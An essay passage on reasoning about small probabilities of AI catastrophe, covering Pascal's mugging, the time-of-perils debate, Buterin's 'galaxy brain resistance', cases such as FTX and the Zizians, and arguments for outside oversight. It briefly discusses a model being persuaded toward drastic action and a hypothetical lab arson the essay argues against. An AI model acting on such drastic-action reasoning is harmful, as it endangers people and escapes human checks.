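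For AI, the choice of cut-off matters less than whether it is applied to one donor or to the whole programme. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom Thorstad quotes, suggest that $1 billion of careful spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. At that chance, the spending would save 80,000 people in expectation, for $12,500 each. A donor who gives $1,000 would then have a 1 in 100 billion chance of preventing the catastrophe, which Borel would ignore. But if a million donors each ignore their own contribution, nobody spends the billion. Donors should apply the cut-off to the whole programme, and people routinely act on chances of that size. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a cyclist runs about a 1 in a million risk of dying in 35 miles, and nobody considers it fanatical to wear a helmet.

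### Frozen seals

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) says that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He thinks the comparison with Pascal's mugging distracts from this simple rule. Price was replying to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and deal with the harms AI was already doing.

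His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened rubber seals in the booster rockets. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied the rockets, had warned of a catastrophe six months earlier. The day before the launch, he and his colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice, and the company's managers overruled them. NASA's management had been aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers thought the true risk was about 1 in 100.

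Boisjoly did not have to prove that the shuttle would explode to justify a delay, because a mistaken delay would lose NASA a few days, while a mistaken launch would kill seven people. Price borrows the philosopher Heather Douglas's observation that good institutions already allow for such differences in how much harm errors do. An emergency room admits many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, to avoid sending home someone who is. A criminal court errs in the other direction and lets some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

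Price takes up the objection that if tiny probabilities count, a claim about a large enough disaster could justify forbidding anything. He grants that the objection is reasonable in general and says that any practical answer will have to rely on the expertise of the people giving the warning. But he thinks the objection is irrelevant to AI, since the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". This seems right, since even 0.38% is about 38 trillion times the probability Pascal gave to the mugger's promise.

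Price's rule is less helpful for deciding what to do next. He suggests commercial aviation as a standard, with roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and calls this a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. But nobody could show that a powerful new technology is that safe, because the chance of a mistake in the safety argument would be larger than 1 in 10 million. His low threshold is sensible for deciding whether to investigate a risk, but requiring proof that a technology falls below it would amount to a ban, which has downsides that must also be weighed.

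### Who has to justify the 1%?

Thorstad and Richard Yetter Chappell, another philosopher, disagree about how much a small probability can justify. In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, Chappell (2025) argues that one credible model with extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high. Suppose a reader gives 99% probability to a model in which a project does 1 unit of good, and 1% to a model in which it does a million. The expected good is about 10,001 units, nearly all of it from the model she thinks is probably wrong. So showing that the high-stakes model is unlikely is not enough to dismiss it.

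The model they have in mind is the "time of perils" hypothesis, under which the risk of extinction is high now but will soon become very low. Without something like it, preventing extinction this century is worth much less than it seems. If the risk stayed at 20% a century, humanity would last only about five centuries on average, whatever anyone did about the risk this century. Thorstad points out that the hypothesis produces astronomical values only if the risk is high this century, perhaps 10–20%, drops by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and then stays low for a million years or longer.

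He objects to giving all this a "nontrivial" probability, such as 1%, without new evidence, because anyone can invent high-stakes stories. His example is the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. He says he would happily give it a probability of less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Most detailed stories about the far future must have very low probabilities, because they contradict one another.

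Thorstad adds that repeating the move lowers the expected value, since each claim given a 1% probability removes two zeros. An estimate that starts at 10⁵² lives stays large after many such claims, but the probability that they are all true shrinks too. After eight claims it is 1 in 10 quadrillion, which is the probability Pascal gave the mugger and is below even Monton's cut-off.

Chappell replied in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had used the 1% figure to illustrate how expected value works, not to persuade people who think the right figure is negligible. He had also made an exception for stories with opposite stakes that cancel out, and he finds the time of carols far less credible than the time of perils. He objected that Thorstad had called the time of perils hypothesis "inconclusive" in earlier work as if that were enough to set it aside.

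Chappell and Thorstad are mostly answering different questions. Chappell is right that "probably false" does not mean "safe to ignore", but Thorstad is also right that this doesn't show that the probability is 1% rather than 1 in a trillion. They still disagree about how believable the hypothesis is before anyone argues for it, and neither the arithmetic nor a rule about who bears the burden of proof can settle that.

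People who want precautions against AI can avoid much of this dispute, because a danger to the 8 billion people now alive is reason enough to act even if humanity has no long future. To answer Thorstad, they still need to justify their probability of catastrophe, but they can now cite experiments for several steps of the argument.

### Arguments that can justify anything

The arithmetic that supports a safety programme can also support a crime. Suppose a man believes that burning down a laboratory would lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000. That would save 800,000 lives in expectation, so by this calculation he should burn it down even if ten people would die in the fire.

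That calculation leaves out a great deal. The deaths are nearly certain, while the benefit depends on every step of the argument for catastrophe and on his guess about what the fire would achieve. The fire might turn the public against everyone who worries about AI, or drive the research somewhere more secretive. It could raise the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, and that would be as hard to notice as a reduction of the same size. Other people are also thinking about this. If 100 people consider a harmful act and each has a 2% chance of wrongly deciding that it is justified, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will do it. People have done serious harm because of this kind of reasoning.

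Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a test for such reasoning in a November 2025 essay, *Galaxy brain resistance*. A style of argument has this resistance if people cannot easily abuse it to justify whatever they had already decided to do for other reasons. He compares this to falsifiability in science and says that arguments that can justify anything "imply nothing". If a reader finds such arguments as convincing for false claims as for true ones, the reader learns nothing from being convinced.

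Buterin takes his examples from the AI, effective altruism and cryptocurrency communities. His worry is illustrated by the familiar AI industry argument that someone is going to build dangerous AI, so careful people had better build it first. This may be true, but it would justify almost any speed of development, and it supports what an ambitious engineer with shares in the company would want to do anyway. One way to test whether she is abusing the argument is to ask what would make her stop. Calculations with 10⁵² future people do badly by Buterin's standard, because they can justify almost any act by giving it a tiny probability of affecting those people. The $10 billion programme does better, because its numbers have limits and other people can dispute them.

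He recommends two defences: holding firm principles that clever reasoning may not override, and avoiding incentives that would distort your reasoning. He applies both when he advises people who want to work on AI safety not to join a company that is making frontier, fully autonomous AI advance even faster. But if all careful people follow this advice, those companies will employ only people who aren't worried.

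Anthropic, one of the companies building such systems, has given its own model a rule much like Buterin's first defence. Its 2026 constitution for Claude tells the model to distrust plausible reasoning that leads towards drastic action. A model needs such a rule even more than a person does. If it accepted a bad argument only once in a million conversations, and had 100 million a day, it would go wrong 100 times a day. Many of the people talking to it would also be looking for an argument that would persuade it.

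### Delays and sabotage

Suppose an act does an amount of good B if the argument behind it is right, and an amount of harm H if the argument is wrong. The act has positive expected value only if the probability that the argument is right is greater than H / (B + H). For a few extra months of safety tests, H might be 1 and B 999, so any probability above 0.1% is enough. For an act with H = 400 and B = 600, the probability must be above 40%.

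Reversible precautions also let people learn while taking them, an advantage this formula omits. The reader who reached 10% by 2026 might go up to 16% or down to 2% after better tests of how models behave. If her estimate falls, she can drop the precaution and avoid further losses from it, whereas a killing could not be undone.

But a precaution may do more harm than it seems to, and be harder to reverse. If AI would soon find treatments that save a million people a year, delaying it by a year would lead to a million deaths, and the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000 to make up for them. Governments can also be slow to repeal restrictions that are no longer needed. Building the technology may be irreversible too. A company that lets everyone download a model cannot get it back, so it also needs to be quite sure of its reasoning, including any long chain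 of argument that the release will be safe.

For violence and other grave harms, a high threshold is probably not enough. The person applying it would be using the same judgement that made the act look attractive, like Karnofsky's drunk man working out how far to discount his plan to jump. If that person counts 10⁵² future people in the benefit, B, the threshold falls almost to zero, whereas a fixed rule against such acts does not depend on the estimate.

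A rule against doing something terrible because of an argument will sometimes forbid the right act. Imagine 1,000 people with arguments for such acts, of whom five are right. If each right act would save 1,000 people and each wrong one would kill 100, a rule that stops them all prevents 99,500 deaths but leaves 5,000 people to die. But if just one of the right acts would save all 8 billion people, the rule does far more harm than good. Its defenders have to say that this case is much rarer than people convinced by such arguments suppose. That is plausible, because burning down one laboratory would hardly ever be the only way to prevent human extinction. The rule also leaves people free to publish their arguments, campaign for a law or ask governments for a treaty. Those routes are slow, so the rule does the most harm when there is no time to convince anyone else, which is also when a mistaken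 person is least likely to be corrected.

Users of Buterin's own platform, Ethereum, once had to decide whether to break a rule of this sort. In 2016 someone exploited a flaw in a program running on Ethereum and drained tens of millions of dollars from it, an episode Cegłowski mentions as evidence that people can't build anything right. The program had followed its instructions exactly, and the point of the system was that nobody could overrule them. Most users, with Buterin's support, agreed to rewrite the record and return the money. A minority kept the original version running because they thought a rule wasn't worth having if people could set it aside for a good enough reason.

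## Are people who believe such arguments poor guides for a technical culture?

A rule against drastic acts works only if people follow it, so the character of the people who believe in a coming catastrophe matters too. Matthew Gray, who answered Cegłowski's talk for MIRI in 2017, counted 22 objections in it. Eleven are about the argument for catastrophe, and the other 11 are about its effects on people who accept it.

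### What the belief does to people

On Idle Words, Cegłowski says he thinks sincere belief in superintelligence makes people grandiose, because the happiness of trillions seems to depend on their work. He thinks it may also make them megalomaniacs, because clever people who expect a machine to take over the world can tell themselves that they should take over first and fix the world.

He also thinks the belief is a religion that appeals to atheists. Its followers expect a future machine that knows everything, can do anything, and is either God or the Devil. They feel they must act at once, and they need money. He counts four ways superintelligence offers immortality, from medicine that keeps the body young to a simulation whose operators have kept a backup of you.

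According to Cegłowski, believers also give one another credit for outlandish ideas, because these show the courage to follow a train of thought "all the way to the last station". Finally, he criticizes what he calls "AI cosplay". Bostrom's book lists six things a machine would have to master to take over the world, including hacking, strategy and social manipulation, and Cegłowski thinks believers in Silicon Valley are working through the list themselves.

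Grandiosity is poor evidence that the belief is false, because anyone who had found a real danger to everybody would also think their work unusually important. The likeness to religion is better evidence, but mainly against the hopeful half of the belief, that people can live forever. People want this to be true, so they will probably accept weak arguments for it. Far fewer want to die along with everyone they know, although some may enjoy being the prophet. Gray points out that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and that you have to look at their arguments and results to tell them apart.

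Rewarding outlandish ideas would be a more serious problem, because a community that applauds strange conclusions will produce more arguments for them, including more bad ones that happen to be convincing. Gray doubts that this happens, since researchers take more interest in Bostrom than in the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose ideas are less carefully reasoned. He also doubts that people who worry about AI are more manipulative than other programmers. But he and Cegłowski are both relying on impressions of people they have met, and neither gives figures.

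### How much should the robes matter?

Gray accepts that a crankish appearance is some evidence against a claim, but thinks it matters much less once you have heard the argument. Similarly, a wet umbrella in the hall is evidence of rain, but you learn nothing more from it if you have already looked out of the window.

This depends on how well you can judge the arguments themselves. Suppose that strange claims from people in robes are true 1% of the time, and those from people in suits 10% of the time. You hear an argument from one of each, and both are equally convincing. If you are five times as likely to find an argument this convincing when its claim is true as when it is false, the claim from the person in robes is 4.8% likely to be true and the claim from the person in suits 36%, so the clothes still make a large difference. But if you are such a good judge that the ratio is 10,000 instead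 of five, the probabilities are 99.0% and 99.9%, and the clothes hardly matter.

Gray's reply therefore works well for mathematics but badly for the visitors with the UFO, because their listener has reason to distrust his own feeling of being convinced. The argument about AI has steps of both kinds. We can now find out whether machines can prove theorems without studying how programmers behave. But a reader judging whether a machine could defeat humanity has mostly analogies to go on, so it is reasonable to ask who is offering them and what they stand to gain.

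Gray also objects that outside-view arguments are too easy to use against correct but unusual views. You can mock a clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4 as easily as one who says that 2 + 2 = 5, but only the second claim implies that 0 = 1. His other example is Norman Borlaug, the American plant scientist whose wheat varieties helped to prevent famine. If Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, people could have dismissed him because almost nobody who says that is right.

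They would have been right to doubt him at first. Suppose that one in 10,000 people who make such a promise can keep it. If Borlaug then ran a successful field trial, and success was 1,000 times as likely if he was one of those people, the probability that he was one would rise to about 9%. A second, independent success of the same strength would raise it to 99%. So people who start with a low probability can still recognize someone like Borlaug, provided that they let him run trials and look at the results. Gray's objection is fair against people who use the outside view as a reason not to look at the evidence.

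He adds that you wouldn't decide how much to spend on nuclear safety by how impressed you were with Leo Szilard's temperament. This is surely true, and it rebuts the claim that the believers' oddities show the belief is false. It doesn't rebut Cegłowski's literal claim that such people should not run a culture, because someone choosing a director for the nuclear safety programme would have good reason to ask about Szilard's temperament.

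Finally, Gray argues that some fields can't rely on experiments. Testing an idea about sandcastles does almost no harm, but testing an aircraft design may kill the pilot, and a full test of an existential risk could kill everyone. People studying such risks must therefore depend heavily on abstract argument. Gray is right that they have no alternative, but needing an argument doesn't make it more reliable. To limit crashes, aircraft designers first test scale models in wind tunnels. Gray himself recommends testing whatever can be tested, and the closest equivalent to wind tunnel tests for this argument is the experiments on AI models since 2016.

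### Are clever people easier to fool?

Cegłowski says many believers are "freakishly smart", and he wonders whether very clever minds are especially vulnerable to the idea. Psychologists have studied a similar question about politics rather than AI.

In the best-known experiment, Kahan, Peters and colleagues gave Americans a small table of invented results and asked what it showed (*Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, 2013). *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of this kind of problem, in which crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Crime therefore rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without, so the figures favour gun control. But many people see that 223 is more than 107 and conclude that gun control makes crime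 worse.

Kahan and colleagues showed people the same numbers, described to some as results from a skin cream trial and to others as results from a study of a gun ban. When the numbers were about guns, people's answers split along political lines and became less accurate. The people who were best with numbers were the most divided, though they should have been the least divided if the cause were simply poor arithmetic. The researchers concluded that these people used their skill selectively, to reach the answer that suited their side.

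This would support Cegłowski's suspicion, but it has not held up well. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* reports a test of a large sample chosen to represent the American public, covering gun control and four other divisive topics. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 13.5). But people who were good with numbers did better whether or not the right answer suited them, and the political gap was no wider among them. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* reports a similar experiment with 1,114 people, on subjects such as masks, vaccines and lockdowns, in which Democrats and Republicans gave much the same answers throughout.

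In work published in 2008, the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West asked American students about a car that was unusually dangerous to people in other vehicles. The students were more willing to ban a German car of this kind from American roads than to ban an American one from German roads. Students with high scores on college entrance tests favoured their own side about as much as the other students did.

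Intelligence therefore seems to protect people from arithmetic mistakes but not from partiality, and there is little good evidence that it makes them more partial. This claim is weaker than Cegłowski's, but it is still a problem for anyone who trusts an argument because brilliant people believe it. The experiments also used short problems with known answers. A long argument about AI can convince only people who are able and willing to follow it, so its believers will tend to be clever even if cleverness doesn't affect how easily people are fooled.

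### Betting the Earth

Some people have done great harm after reasoning in unusual ways about large stakes. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and one of the largest donors to effective altruism. Cowen described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said he would play if the second Earth really doubled the value of the first. Cowen asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing, until nothing was left. Bankman-Fried answered that he might instead end up with something enormously valuable.

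After ten rounds, the chance that anything survives is about 1 in 840. If it does, there are 1,024 Earths, so the expected number is 1.22, which is more than one. After 100 rounds, the expected number is more than seven, but the chance that anyone is alive is less than 1 in 10²⁹. Most people would take this as a reason not to choose by expected value alone.

FTX collapsed that November, with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing. Bankman-Fried pleaded not guilty, but a jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Caroline Ellison, a former colleague who had pleaded guilty, testified that he believed in doing whatever produced the most good and didn't think rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" fitted that outlook.

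That makes it plausible that his philosophy contributed to the crime. But his reasoning was a single multiplication rather than a long chain, and he was willing to act on it with other people's money. Many financiers with no interest in philosophy have also lost their customers' deposits and lied about it.

### Six deaths

The other notorious case is the group that outsiders call the Zizians, after Ziz LaSota, whom the authorities describe as its apparent leader. The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) describes them as young, highly intelligent computer scientists who appear to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI. Investigators have linked the group to six deaths since 2022, two of them of its own members. In February 2026, seven members were in jail in three states, and none of the cases had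 gone to trial. The cases have moved slowly:

- **California.** Prosecutors charged two members over a 2022 attack on their landlord, Curtis Lind, during which another member died. They charged a third with killing Lind in January 2025. A lawyer for one of the first two says his client is not guilty.
- **Vermont.** Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murdering a border agent, David Maland, in January 2025, and could face the death penalty. In September 2026 the court held its first hearing in more than a year, as Keays (2026) reports in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, and the judge set another for 23 November.
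- **Pennsylvania.** In June 2026 prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko with the first-degree murder of her parents, who died at the end of 2022. She had earlier denied any part in it, according to Keays (2026), in *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged*.
- **Maryland.** LaSota will represent herself against a federal gun charge, according to Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*.

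Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in August 2025, is the fullest account of how beliefs might lead to such things. Brennan belongs to the rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's essays on how to think, and interviewed ten people connected with troubled groups on the community's edges. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen such groups, most far less harmful than the Zizians.

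Scholars of cults often treat the beliefs as secondary and blame isolation, lack of sleep or a manipulative leader. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that the beliefs came first. Brennan thinks the Zizians became violent because of an obscure version of decision theory (the study of how to choose between actions) under which a person should always escalate when threatened. They had argued for it seriously for years. The man accused of killing Lind seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so it is hard to blame his isolation within the group.

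Such a rule can deter threats, since nobody gains by threatening a person who is certain to fight back, but only if the other side knows this and is free to retreat. An armed officer at a roadside stop may not know it or be able to retreat. If Brennan is right about the motive, the fatal mistake was an untested premise about how other people would behave. Brennan admits that any account of the group's inner life is speculative, because the group has no former members to ask. No trial has yet tested the explanation either.

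### The same belief in another house

Brennan also describes a group that turned out well, Benton House, which recruited talented young rationalists. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he moved in. He recalled telling himself in the mornings that the entire future of the universe depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program. The thought was grandiose, but he learned to program, recovered, and now has an ordinary job and gives money to AI safety and global health.

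Leverage Research, a private research organisation, set out to build a complete theory of the mind. In some of its research groups, members held exhausting sessions on one another's psychology and came to believe in demons, at first as a metaphor. Their employer provided their housing, meals and therapy, and the groups kept their research secret from one another, so the sensible groups couldn't correct the others. Another Leverage group, which was working on a cryptocurrency, stayed fairly normal. Brennan finds that, in general, groups did better when they had to write software or publish papers, because they could then see from real-world results when they were failing.

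A leader can also choose which criticism people hear. When a member of Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, objected to the leader's behaviour, the leader would ask several followers to speak to the objector. If three of the four told him that he was in the wrong, he sent the fourth. If each follower has only a 25% chance of taking his side, there is a 68% chance that at least one of four will. Most objectors will then hear from a friend who thinks the leader is right, and never learn that the others disagreed.

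In a version of Cegłowski's charge, Brennan advises readers to trust an argument less as it gets longer and more abstract. Brennan is especially wary of chains of reasoning that conclude it's all right to hurt people, or that nothing else matters. This is good advice about how to act, but it is too simple as a rule about belief, since a long proof can be certain and one bad premise can make a short argument worthless. Unlike Cegłowski, though, Brennan doesn't want people to stop following strange arguments. Rationalists took Covid-19 and the dangers of AI seriously early on, which they could not have done if they had believed only what everyone else did.

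### What half a dozen groups can prove

One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, just dysfunctional in more interesting ways. Nobody can tell whether that is true from a list of scandals, because the people who compiled it were looking for scandals.

Four of the six people who died were not members of the Zizians. Whether four deaths is unusually many depends on the size of the rationalist community, and nobody has a membership list. Americans commit about 5 homicides a year for every 100,000 people. At that rate, we should expect roughly two homicides from 2022 to 2025 if the community has 10,000 members, and roughly 20 if it has 100,000. We should also compare the community with other educated young people who write software, who surely kill less often than the average American. And if one small group was responsible for all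 four deaths, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

The cases refute the idea that studying how to reason well makes people safe. They can also suggest possible causes, such as secrecy or a leader who controls housing and work. But Brennan chose groups already known to have gone wrong and knew many of the interviewees personally, so the contrast with Benton House is only a reason to investigate further. To learn whether belief in an AI catastrophe makes people worse leaders, someone would have to compare leaders who believe in it with similar leaders who don't, and choose them before knowing how they turned out.

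### The optimists

Cegłowski aimed his charge at people who expect a disaster, but two of the people he criticises soon afterwards in the talk are better known for their optimism. He says that Ray Kurzweil has a job at Google and believes he will never die. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and now runs OpenAI, had teams working on reinventing cities.

The argument that we could live for ever is at least as long as the argument for catastrophe. One version requires that machines become far more intelligent than people, stay friendly, and invent a way to scan a brain, and that the resulting copy really be you. Bryan Caplan doubted that last step when Hanson explained his plan to have his head frozen. Someone who gives each of these four steps an 80% chance should give the whole argument a 41% chance. If confidence in long abstract arguments disqualifies leaders who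 warn that superintelligence will kill us, it also disqualifies leaders who promise that it will cure death.

Sceptics can make this mistake too. Cegłowski's argument that an AI would need a long childhood was also a chain of abstract reasoning about something nobody had built, and it turned out to be wrong. He stated it quite confidently, though he allowed that a machine might go through the process faster.

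### What should a culture do with strange warnings?

A culture that refused to listen to abstract warnings would have been slower to protect the ozone layer, because in 1974 nobody could see any damage. It would also avoid a great deal of trouble. Whether that outweighs the harm from responding slowly to real dangers depends on how much trouble listening causes.

Suppose 20 strange warnings reach a government, one is true, and catching it early would save $10 billion. Investigating a warning costs $20 million, and acting on one in full costs $1 billion. Ignoring them all would cost the government $10 billion, acting on them all would cost $20 billion, and investigating them all and then acting on the true one would cost $1.4 billion. Real investigations can fail, but even if they wrongly cleared the true warning half the time, the government would be far better off, on average, than under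 either of the other policies.

A culture can therefore benefit from such warnings without putting the people who produce them in charge. It can employ someone with Szilard's imagination and let other people control the budget. This would address much of Cegłowski's worry without anyone having to decide whether the warnings are preposterous.

It would also deal with what seems the most dangerous cause in these cases, which is power that almost nobody can check. Several of the cases involved bad reasoning, but people reason badly every day without hurting anyone. Blume's sense of his own importance did no harm in a house where it sent him off to learn a trade. Isolation made things worse at Leverage, where the damage fell mostly on the people inside. Bankman-Fried could do billions of dollars' worth of harm because he controlled billions of dollars and almost nobody could refuse him. John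 Ray, who took over FTX in bankruptcy and had earlier cleaned up after the fraud at Enron, told the court that he had never seen such a complete failure of corporate controls.

How much confidence is safe also depends on how much power a person has. A programmer with no authority who is 90% sure of a mistaken argument may do little harm, but the head of a company that builds powerful AI may release his next model if he is equally sure that it is harmless. An outside board needs to see his evidence and be able to stop the release without his permission, but it doesn't need to know whether he is a prophet or a crank.
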